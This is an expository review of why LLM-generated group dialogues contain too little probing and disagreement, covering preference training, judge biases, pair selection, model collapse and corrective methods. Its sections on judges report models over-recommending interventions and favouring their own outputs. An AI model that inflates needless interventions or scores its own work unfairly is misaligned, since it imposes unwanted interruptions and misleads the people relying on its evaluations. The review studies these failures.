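To study questions in conversation, *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) used 100 human conversations from each of three collections, in which one person comforts, teaches or persuades another. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. They counted clarification requests and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something the other person said. The table shows the share of turns containing each.

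| Conversations | Follow-ups: people | Follow-ups: GPT-3.5 | Clarification: people | Clarification: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% | 10.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Teaching | 12.0% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

The model asked far fewer questions than people did when giving support or persuading. When teaching, it asked about as many follow-up questions as people did, but often at different points. Cohen's kappa between the model's follow-ups and the human teachers' was 0.17.

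A likely reason is that developers train assistants to answer rather than ask. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, Shaikh and colleagues found questions in 13.8 per cent of the preferred examples and 18.4 per cent of the rejected ones. Training on these pairs gives a model a small but steady push towards answering.

Researchers tested the effect by training Mistral, a seven-billion-parameter model, and checking it at ten points in each stage. Supervised fine-tuning had no clear effect on whether the model asked questions where people did. During DPO on UltraFeedback, the match steadily worsened, with a correlation of −0.70 between the amount of training and agreement on follow-ups. The effect on the number of questions is less certain. In the emotional support conversations, follow-ups fell from 20 to 16 per cent of turns, but the confidence intervals overlap, and acknowledgements such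 as "I see" rose from 12 to 19 per cent. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that preference training makes the model ask questions in the wrong places than that it makes the model ask fewer.

A later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs of real use from two services built on OpenAI's models. Users asked for clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the models in 2 per cent of theirs. Users also made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as the models. In 45 per cent of their turns, the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

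Part of that difference comes from the roles, because the person who wants something has more reason to ask. In the same study's conversations where a human played the assistant, the human also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of turns, so the models' clarification rate may be normal for an assistant. The models' follow-up rate is harder to explain by role, since users made only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the collections.

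A model that generates a group dialogue has to write as ordinary participants, and there is evidence that an assistant's habits persist in that role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) had models play the user in conversations with an assistant. The prompts told them to behave like users, for example by spreading a request over several turns and making occasional typing errors. On a measure where a higher score means that two opening messages share fewer words, real users scored 94 per cent and GPT-4o scored 74 per cent. A small model that the researchers had trained on users' messages scored 95 per cent.

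Models that imitated Wikipedia's editors did not ask too few questions. They were writing as participants in a real discussion, so perhaps a detailed human context can override the assistant's habit of answering. Their negative comments were still too rare, so disagreement may be harder to restore than questions.

### A request for conflict

A prompt that asks for conflict can produce the opposite error. GPT-4o, for example, had to find a fixed number of conflicts in each stretch of transcript. If that number is three and 100 stretches contain 20 real conflicts in total, GPT-4o will report 300 conflicts, of which at least 280, or 93 per cent, are invented or repeated.

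Softer wording can also overshoot. Shaikh and colleagues added an instruction to GPT-3.5's prompt for the emotional support conversations, asking it to seek clarification when necessary, ask follow-up questions to keep the conversation going, and show empathy by acknowledging what the other person had said.

| Act | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% | 10.8% | 42.3% |
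| Clarification | 3.1% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 1.1% | 2.5% |

A single instruction raised follow-ups to one and a half times the human rate, while clarification requests and acknowledgements stayed well below human rates. A developer who counted only the total number of questions would see that the shortage had gone and might miss that the model still seldom asked what people meant.

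With the instruction, the model's follow-ups matched people's more closely. Cohen's kappa between them rose from 0.12 to 0.26, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the extra follow-ups were not placed at random. Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement minimal, but kappa between people was only 0.36, so the instruction closed more than half of the gap. For clarification requests, agreement remained no better than chance. An instruction can therefore improve the placement of some questions while still producing too many of them.

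This cause also helps explain why the simulated disputes contain an excess of anger and the simulated debates an excess of persistent disagreement. Asking a model for a "dispute" or a "debate" is already asking for conflict. A person in a debate may concede a point or lose interest, but a model keeps to the kind of scene it was told to write.

### One writer for all the speakers

When people talk, each of them knows some things that the others don't. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $K_j$ is what speaker $j$ knows, then the next thing that speaker says, $u$, follows a distribution

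$$P(u\mid h,K_j).$$

A model that writes the whole conversation in one call has everyone's knowledge in front of it, and writes from

$$P(u\mid h,K_1,\dots,K_n).$$

The difference matters most for misunderstandings. Suppose P1 in the Weights Task says "now try the other one", meaning the blue block, and P2 picks up the green one. Between people, this happens because P2 can't tell which block P1 means. A single writer has already decided what "the other one" refers to, so P2 will pick the right block unless the writer stages a mistake. Someone in the dialogue usually notices a staged mistake at once and corrects it in the next line. The dialogue then contains confusion, but few of the small, unnoticed misunderstandings that a good probing question would reveal.

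Naous and colleagues tested simulators that played only the user, not both speakers. When a simulator received every detail of what its user wanted, it mostly repeated the details. A short description of the general goal produced more realistic messages. In another test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it was unsure and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed to ask wouldn't know, but a language model often does. Assistants playing users gave an answer more often than the model trained on users' messages. Separate calls would not remove a model's knowledge of the answer, just as they would not remove its knowledge of the textbook answer to the card task.

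Shared knowledge is the least well supported of the five causes. It is probably not the main reason simulated groups agree so much, because Shao's groups did so even with a separate agent for each participant. A direct test would have one model write the same characters either in one call or in separate calls, with shared or private knowledge in each case. Annotators could then count the misunderstandings that no prompt had asked for.

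### Whether more capable models do worse

Nath and colleagues call GPT-4o a high-capacity model and warn that even such models have biases, for instance towards certain lengths and styles. High capacity therefore doesn't prevent skew. Comparing an old, small model with a new, large one can't show whether capacity makes skew worse, because the two also differ in training.

Springer and colleagues separated the effects of size and instruction tuning by comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions at several sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for Qwen2.5 and from 1 to 70 billion for Llama 3. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a judge model described each story's genre, location, main character and five other features in one word each. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied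 stories. The exception was Llama when the prompt asked for several stories together, where size made little difference.

Size alone therefore doesn't reduce variety. Springer and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns the narrow range of its fine-tuning data more exactly. In their own training runs, the models that fitted those data best produced the least varied output, and adding more examples reduced variety further. These runs used only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect can occur without preference training. The released Qwen and Llama assistants had gone through more than one kind of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

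*The Alignment Tax* also links the problem to scale, but its comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size because the models come from different families and were trained differently. All ten answers fell into one group on 28.5 per cent of questions for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, and on 4 per cent for the smaller model after DPO.

The best comparison of model sizes for dialogue comes from Naous and colleagues. They gave each model a short description of what the user wanted, then measured its perplexity on users' messages from a collection of conversations it had not been trained on. Lower perplexity means the model assigns higher probability to the real text.

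| Model | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.5 | 40.9 |
| Assistant playing a user | 20.8 | 36.3 |
| Model trained on users' messages | 10.3 | 7.4 |

The larger assistant predicted users less well than the smaller one, but among models trained on users' messages the larger one did better. As with the stories, extra capacity helps or hurts depending on what the model has learned to imitate. This evidence is limited because the two sizes of Llama come from different releases, and because a model can predict messages well and still produce the wrong mix of behaviours when it writes its own. The base models also did worse than the assistants here, probably in part because they had never learned the format of a chat. However, user models trained from base models predicted users' messages better than those trained from assistants.

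Other studies of dialogue suggest that training matters more than capacity. In the emotional support conversations, GPT-4 asked follow-up questions in 12.3 per cent of turns, slightly more often than the weaker GPT-3.5 behind ChatGPT. But another version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained by an older method, asked them in 29.4 per cent of turns, close to the human 27.9. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models ask a question when a request needs one and simply answer when it doesn't. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored about the same, choosing correctly 25.3 and 24.5 per cent of the time, and both almost always answered straight away. The labels in this test are rough because they depend on a program's prediction of how the user would have continued.

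Larger models may even do better when the prompt asks for variety. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini for several replies with probabilities in the charity dialogues, and GPT-4.1 came closer to the human donations. In creative writing, the same kind of prompt increased variety one and a half to two times as much in large models as in small ones.

Switching to a different model, of whatever size, may not solve the problem, because models also resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from more than 70 models. The average embedding similarity between the answers of two different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a social media page. A developer who mixes dialogues from several models may therefore gain less variety than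 the number of models suggests.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures need a better baseline, because answers to the same request share a topic and a format and so look alike even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests.

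Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 recent models write 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the responses mentioned a river. The other comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket and many rarer choices. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics. Much of the rarer material came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. If dialogue follows the same pattern, a model can still produce unusual exchanges, but a developer who samples one dialogue at a time will seldom see them.

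Results from the newest models don't show how capacity affects probing and disagreement in dialogue. Kamoi and colleagues and Bian and colleagues reported mixed results, but the models differed in size, data and training all at once. To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same data, have them write dialogue for the same group task, and count the behaviours before and after preference training.

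## How scoring, pairing and retraining amplify the skew

A training set can become skewed when the dialogues are generated, and each step after that can enlarge a skew from the step before. A model marks the points where somebody should intervene and scores the possible interventions. A program then turns the scores into preference pairs, and developers may later put the trained model's own output into the next training set.

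### Labels where people see nothing to fix

GPT-4o found far more conflicts in the card-task chats than human annotators found disagreements, partly because its prompt demanded a fixed number. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos, July 2026) suggests that models can be too ready to recommend intervening even without a quota. Ten trained annotators and six open models read six-comment excerpts from forums, debates, radio programmes and other discussions. For each excerpt, they rated whether a facilitator, a person who keeps a discussion on course, should encourage something, discourage something or stay out. Most of the annotators usually favoured staying out. The models favoured intervening much more often, mainly to encourage.

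The researchers then looked closely at 36 excerpts with extreme disagreement:

| Label | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 52.3% | 5.4% |
| Discourage | 22.7% | 29.6% |
| Both | 19.4% | 3.7% |
| Stay out | 5.6% | 61.3% |

The table covers 36 excerpts chosen because no person agreed with the models' majority label, so a wide gap was guaranteed. These excerpts are only 5 per cent of the 721 usable ones. The table therefore describes the models' worst errors and does not estimate how common such errors are.

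Many of the 36 have almost no content, such as greetings or a moderator managing turns. In others, one person tells a long story and nobody else says much. But the models also missed real problems. In an argument about gender roles and childcare, one participant posted a crude description of pregnancy aimed at another. All ten people wanted a facilitator to discourage this, while three of the six models labeled the exchange as one to encourage. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that these models responded to the back-and-forth of arguments and overlooked the hostility. A model that labels training data in the same way could mark a quarrel as productive disagreement.

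The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The annotators' guidelines included a warning that too many interventions annoy participants, but the models' main prompt did not. Prompts with and without such a warning mostly produced the same labels, though for one small model the labels matched only about 59 per cent of the time. All six models are also well behind current ones.

Models can also predict too few interventions. In a second test, they predicted whether the real facilitator would speak next. In online consultations about US regulations, the larger Qwen model predicted only 2 per cent of the facilitators' interventions. The smaller OLMo model predicted 99 per cent, but only because it predicted one at nearly every point. A developer has to test the particular model and prompt against people before trusting the labels.

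A model that marks too many points in a chat as openings for a question does the most damage when real openings are rare. Suppose a question would help at 10 of every 100 points, and the model marks 9 of those 10 but also 30 per cent of the other 90. It has then marked 36 points, 27 of them wrongly. If each marked point becomes a preference pair, three quarters of the pairs train a model on what to say at points where it should say nothing.

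### Scores that favour length

A judge model has a length bias if it scores longer responses higher than their content deserves. Some judges have the opposite bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of answers, each made up of an answer and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. It measured bias as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. The score was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

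GPT-4o, which scored the friction interventions, therefore looks neutral. But −0.04 is a difference of only two pairs out of 50, so the test could have missed a moderate bias in either direction. Soumik found a larger bias towards text with formatting such as headings and bullet points. That bias matters less for interventions of one or two sentences, which have little formatting.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges preferred the longer of two summaries in about 74 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner. After the models rewrote their summaries to nearly the same length, the figure fell to about 57 per cent. Some of the original preference may not have been bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

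Reward models, which developers train specifically to score responses, also differ in whether they favour long or short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. An older model picked the correct solution 84 per cent of the time when it was the long one and 50 per cent when it was the short one. The other four did better when the correct solution was short.

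Response length carries some information about quality, so developers can't treat it as just noise. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred responses in preference datasets, so reward models learn to use length as a proxy for quality. But two methods for reducing the influence of length also made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer response.

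Whatever the judge's taste, a developer can check whether the finished pairs offer length as a shortcut. Nath and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of intervention lengths in tokens. If lengths are roughly normal and independent within a pair, the chance that the preferred intervention is the longer one is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2+\sigma_l^2}}\right),$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation for preferred interventions, $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are those for rejected ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the simulated Weights Task set, this is $\Phi(5.32/6.31)\approx0.80$.

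| Training pairs | Preferred (tokens) | Rejected (tokens) | Chance that the preferred one is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights Task, simulated | 21.20 ± 5.12 | 15.88 ± 3.68 | 80% |
| Card task | 24.03 ± 4.65 | 23.95 ± 4.10 | 51% |
| Weights Task, human transcripts | 16.85 ± 3.47 | 17.12 ± 3.51 | 48% |

In the simulated set, a model could rank four out of five pairs correctly by choosing the longer intervention, without learning anything about the blocks. In the other two sets, choosing the longer one works no better than chance.

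GPT-4o scored all three sets, so a fixed preference for length can't explain why only one has the length gap. The procedure is a likelier explanation, because GPT-4o wrote and ranked six interventions for the same conflict only in the simulated set. Its better ones may have been longer because they mentioned particular blocks or weighings. Length remains a shortcut in either case, and a common safeguard would not remove it. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping pairs in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, but the ratio of average lengths in the simulated set is only 1.33.

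Each intervention also has a written rationale, and the length pattern for rationales is the reverse of the one for interventions. In the simulated set, preferred and rejected rationales are about equally long. In the card-task set, preferred rationales average 22.8 tokens and rejected ones 19.6, and in the set built on human Weights Task transcripts the averages are 44.2 and 40.0. Training a model to write rationales as well as interventions would therefore reintroduce a length cue in the two sets that seemed free of one.

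### Scores from the model that wrote the text

Judge models may also favour text they wrote themselves. This self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it chose one designated answer over another when it had written neither. Of 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 showed almost no preference. The differences ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

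Judge models can favour their own responses even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that a program can check, such as whether a response contains commas. When a response failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The bias was strongest when a judge compared two responses directly, which is how many developers build preference pairs. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

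Other results suggest that much of the self-preference reported earlier came from how researchers measured it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and compared judges' votes for their own wrong answers with their votes for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. On average, 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference came from judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

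Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices. Seven gave their own choices higher average scores, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. But the same choices scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called them "your own selection" than when it attributed them to another model.

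Yet *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (November 2026) also controls for quality and still finds self-preference. It compares the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the ranks other judges give that answer. The safest reading is that some judges have the bias and others don't, so developers have to measure it in the judge they use. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found relatively little in GPT-4o, though in a test of models that judge images as well as text.

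In the friction datasets, GPT-4o wrote both interventions in nearly every pair, so a bias toward its own text would raise both scores without changing the ranking. If a developer instead paired human questions with a model's and used that model as the judge, the same bias would put more of the human questions on the rejected side, and training would make them less likely.

The order in which GPT-4o wrote the card-task pairs is a bigger concern. Its prompt includes a form with one section for the preferred intervention and one for the less preferred, each with fields for a statement, a rationale and a score, in that order. The preference was therefore fixed before GPT-4o wrote either intervention. The average scores, 8.03 for the preferred interventions and 3.96 for the less preferred, show that it filled in the form consistently, but they are not independent judgements of two finished texts.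 GPT-4o also wrote the less preferred interventions to be deliberately bad, so they may differ from the mistakes a trained model would make by itself.

### What the human check supports

When two annotators checked 50 of GPT-4o's rankings from each task, their kappa was 0.92 for the card task and 0.58 for the Weights Task. If they chose each option about equally often, they agreed on about 96 per cent of pairs in the card task and 79 per cent in the Weights Task. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* reports the same two values for the same number of pairs and the same kind of annotators, so both papers probably describe the same check.

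The annotators also rated each intervention's reasoning, how specific it was and how much it provoked thought. They hardly agreed on these ratings. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.205 for the card task and 0.004 for the Weights Task. The average ratings were close to neutral, although the annotators could usually tell which of two interventions was better.

Nath and colleagues suggest that these may be the wrong qualities to measure. Judge models often give higher scores to specific detail, but when everyone in a conversation can see the same cards, extra detail may only repeat what they know. This makes the length shortcut in the simulated set more worrying, since a trained model could learn to produce long, specific interventions that a group finds tedious.

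A preference pair records only which intervention is better, so the labels can be right even when agreement on the qualities is low. But when it is low, a developer can't determine from the labels alone what a model trained on them will learn to favor.

### How the choice of pairs exaggerates a preference

After a judge scores several candidates for the same context, the developer chooses which ones to pair. A common rule, best against worst, pairs the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one and discards the others. The role-play in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* uses this rule, as does *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which scores four responses to each prompt. The rule is attractive because a wide gap in scores is less likely to be a judge's error than a narrow one.

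The rule also turns a slight preference into a strong pattern. Suppose 12 per cent of candidates are of one type, for instance questions that begin by summing up what everyone has said, and the judge always scores this type a little higher than the rest. The best of $K$ candidates will be of this type whenever at least one candidate is, which has probability

$$1-(1-0.12)^K.$$

With two candidates, 23 per cent of the preferred responses are of this type, and with six, 54 per cent are. The type almost never appears among the rejected responses. Even a tiny preference in the judge is enough to cause this, as long as it is consistent.

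Generating more candidates is supposed to improve the data, but it also amplifies the judge's biases, including weaker ones. If scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the preferred response is the longer one in about 60 per cent of pairs when there are two candidates and about 71 per cent when there are six.

For the simulated Weights Task set, Nath and colleagues paired the lowest-scoring of the six interventions with every higher-scoring one. Six candidates allow 15 comparisons, but this rule keeps at most five, all involving the worst candidate. The data thus contain a lot of information about what to avoid but none about how the five better candidates compare with each other.

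If the six scores are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 2, the intervention that scored 5 appears in the data only as a preferred response, even if it is a vague "Shall we check that again?", because it is compared only with the one that scored 2. The worst intervention appears five times as the rejected response, so the 56,698 pairs could contain as few as 11,340 different rejected interventions. If the worst one is short, the model is trained against a short response five times for one conflict.

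Research on DPO suggests that the weak preferred responses are the bigger problem. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what a model can learn. It cites earlier work in which pairing the best candidate with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. When the lowest-scoring of six candidates is paired with each of the others, four out of five preferred responses are not the best one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) proposes using the best of all the candidates as the preferred response and the lowest-scoring of five random candidates as the rejected one. Generating more candidates then improves the preferred response without making the rejected one more extreme.

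Researchers still disagree about how different the two responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes some who want the largest possible gap in quality and others who want minimal differences. Small differences seem especially important for interventions. A group that has overlooked the 9 needs a question about the 9, and a similar question about the 6 could confirm its mistake. The card-task pairs differ by an average of four points out of ten, so they may teach a model to avoid obviously bad questions but not to choose between two plausible ones.

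### When the output becomes training data

A further risk arises when developers train a new model on text from an old one. If an act makes up a share $p$ of messages, the chance that a sample of $n$ independent messages contains none is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The next table uses the share of disagreement in the card-task chats (0.8 per cent), the share of messages suggesting the opposite of what the group has been considering (0.3 per cent), and the share of disagreement left after applying the typicality bias formula with $\gamma = 2$ (0.007 per cent).

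| Share of messages | None in 280 messages | None in 1,400 | None in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 11% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.3% | 43% | 1.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.007% | 98% | 91% | 38% |

If disagreement occurred at the human rate, a set as large as the card-task collection would not lose it by chance alone. At the lower rate in model-generated data, a set of that size has a 38 per cent chance of containing no disagreement. The real chances of losing a rare act are higher, because messages in a chat tend to resemble each other. A model trained only on a sample without the act has no example of it to imitate.

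Repeated training of this kind can lead to model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation learns from the output of earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up: the sampling error just described, a model's inability to represent the true distribution exactly, and imperfections in the training procedure.

The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024). *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises its finding as follows: indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which rare events disappear and the model's behaviour narrows. Rare acts such as probing and disagreement are therefore at risk.

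Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the outcome depends on whether developers keep the original data. Errors compound if each new synthetic set replaces the previous data, but keeping the human data and adding synthetic data to them "breaks the curse of recursion", as *SynthSentry* (2026) puts it.

Later work has largely confirmed that replacing all the data is dangerous. For data from a normal distribution, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that after $T$ generations of replacement the expected distance from the original distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

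$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{T^2 d}{128\pi n}\right),$$

where $d$ is the effective number of dimensions and $n$ the smallest sample size. With $d=100$ and $n=1{,}000$, the minimum distance is 0.02 after 10 generations and 0.46 after 50. Larger samples delay the collapse, but keeping some real data changes the outcome, and the paper argues that even 1 per cent makes a qualitative difference. Dialogue is far more complicated than a normal distribution, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and can't predict how fast a dialogue model would deteriorate.

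It is less clear how well the human data protect against collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises work showing that stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data developers keep and how the training set grows. Even if they keep everything, collapse is only ruled out under further mathematical conditions. Biased selection of samples can speed up collapse, which is a reason for concern about datasets filtered by a judge model.

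Some results seem to conflict because researchers mean different things by collapse. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That is a much milder failure than becoming useless, and the survey also notes an argument that many catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if it does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A developer with only ten recordings doesn't have that much natural data, and would want to know whether adding synthetic data is better than using the ten recordings alone.

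Developers can also avoid training each model on top of the last. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a strong model supplies verified answers, and each round then retrains the same base model on all the data so far. This suits tasks where a model can reliably verify an answer. Similarly, in *SynthSentry*, selecting data by preference is guaranteed to serve human preferences only when the selection is reliable. A model can verify the solution to the card task, but no such check exists for whether someone should have asked a question after the twelfth message.

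The friction datasets have been through only one generation. GPT-4o wrote the data and Llama 3 8B learned from them, so collapse over many generations can't explain their current skew. Collapse would become a danger if developers built the next dataset from the trained models' dialogues. The simulated Weights Task set would be more exposed than the card-task pairs, because it contains no human dialogue, while the pairs still have human conversations as their contexts.

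Keeping the human data would prevent rare acts from vanishing, but it would not keep their share constant. Suppose a developer starts with the 14,003 card-task messages, 111 of which are disagreements, and each round adds another 14,003 synthetic messages with no disagreements. All 111 disagreements stay in the dataset, but their share falls from 0.8 per cent to 0.4 per cent after one round, 0.2 per cent after three and 0.08 per cent after nine.

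## Correcting the data before training

Before correcting a skew, a developer has to decide how often each act should appear in the data. A model that plays the other members of a group, for training or testing, should probe and disagree about as often as people do, but a model meant to intervene needs more examples of these acts than human proportions provide. Only about one card-task message in thirty asks about somebody's reasoning, so nearly all the training data would be other remarks if it matched those proportions. Developers therefore oversample rare acts, giving them a larger share of the training data than they have in real conversation.

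Oversampling gives a model more good questions to learn from, but it also trains the model to produce them too often. Preference pairs have the same problem because every pair contains an intervention. One solution is to train a separate detector to predict when the model should speak, and then correct the detector's probabilities.

### Correcting the timing after oversampling

Suppose half of a detector's training examples are moments that call for a probing question. In real chats the share is much lower. Let $s$ be the probability the detector reports, $\pi_0$ the share of such moments in its training data and $\pi$ their share in real use. Bayes' rule gives the corrected probability $p$:

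$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

When $\pi_0$ is one half, the last denominator is 1. If $\pi$ is 12.4 per cent, the human rate of probing, the detector's odds are multiplied by $0.124/0.876\approx0.14$. A reported probability of 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, then falls to odds of 0.57 to 1, or about 36 per cent.

| Detector reports | Corrected, if the true rate is 12.4% | Corrected, if the true rate is 0.8% |
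|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 36% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 56% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 73% | 13% |

The corrected figure is the $p$ in the earlier rule that a question is worth asking when $pL>c$. If a mistake harms the group five times as much as an interruption does, and a well-timed question always prevents the mistake, the model should speak whenever $p$ is above 20 per cent. After correction, a reported 80 per cent exceeds that threshold if the true rate is 12.4 per cent, but even a reported 95 per cent falls below it if the true rate is 0.8 per cent.

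The correction works only if the training examples of each kind resemble the real ones. A detector trained on conflicts that GPT-4o invented may have learned to recognise those rather than real conflicts, and adjusting the odds won't fix that. The 12.4 per cent figure is also only a stand-in for how often a question would help, since it measures how often people probe, including requests for final agreement. To estimate how often a question would help, annotators would have to label a random sample of moments from real chats. The same sample can test the corrected probabilities, since about 36 per cent of the moments given a probability of 36 per cent should need a question.

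Some evidence suggests that deliberately constructed examples of a rare class can train a good detector. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied users who make a request that conflicts with an earlier one but don't mention the conflict. In one example, a user planning a trip with his wife and children later asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. When 16 models simply answered such messages, they pointed out the conflict 20 per cent of the time on average.

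To make training examples, the researchers extracted the user's requirements from real conversations, changed them to create a conflict, and wrote the result as a new message. A verifier then checked each example. After training on 2,487 of them, a four-billion-parameter model outperformed the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 on the researchers' benchmark. In a preliminary test without this training, the small model had found only 8 per cent of the implicit conflicts, against 40 per cent for Claude. These conflicts are between one person's own requests, though, and a benchmark built around conflicts can't measure how many false alarms the model would raise in ordinary chats.

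### Collecting more human disagreement

The most direct remedy is to record conversations in which people have more to disagree about. *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (Zhu, Bradford and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting information among the participants. Three "directors" tell a "builder" how to assemble a structure from large Lego blocks. Each director has a picture of one side of the structure but doesn't know which side it is, and only the builder may touch the blocks. The task ends when all three directors agree that the structure matches their pictures. In the Weights Task, by contrast, everyone sees the same blocks and scale.

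Ten groups produced 3,112 utterances in just under two hours. Each participant received 15 dollars, for a total of 600 dollars, or 19 cents per utterance before transcription and annotation. One of the groups failed, which makes its data valuable because all ten Weights Task groups succeeded. But that group took 54 minutes, and its four members produced 45 per cent of the utterances in the collection.

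Zhu and colleagues labelled the block positions described in the remarks but did not count probing or disagreement, so we don't know how much splitting the information increased either one. The disagreements may also differ in kind from those in the card task. Each director's picture is accurate, so a group can settle a conflict by combining the pictures. A model trained on these conversations might learn to ask "What do you see from your side?" more often than "Why do you think so?"

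In the card task, everyone answers alone before the discussion, so researchers could group people whose first answers differ. This would avoid groups where everyone makes the same mistake, but it would require more recruits because most people choose the same two cards.

Developers can also record disagreement among raters about which response is best, but raters can only express a preference if the candidates differ in the relevant way. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the responses of 21 models. The models' English responses matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences. The researchers also drew sets of four responses from the same model. On average, only 15 per cent of these sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, and 30 per cent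 contained one that stressed economic and physical security.

To correct this, the researchers used a single prompt that asked for four responses representing "diverse values". The shares rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

The varied candidates also made better training data. A GPT-4o judge looking for a particular value compared the fine-tuned models with the original model. Models trained on independently sampled candidates had win rates close to chance, while those trained on varied candidates won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. One model asked for variety supplied better candidates than 21 models sampled independently. The same judge had labelled the training pairs, so the experiment shows that the models could learn the judge's preferences, but not that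 people would prefer the trained models.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, who earned $28 to $90 an hour. At least ten people rated the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, and 44 per cent of the comparisons include a written reason.

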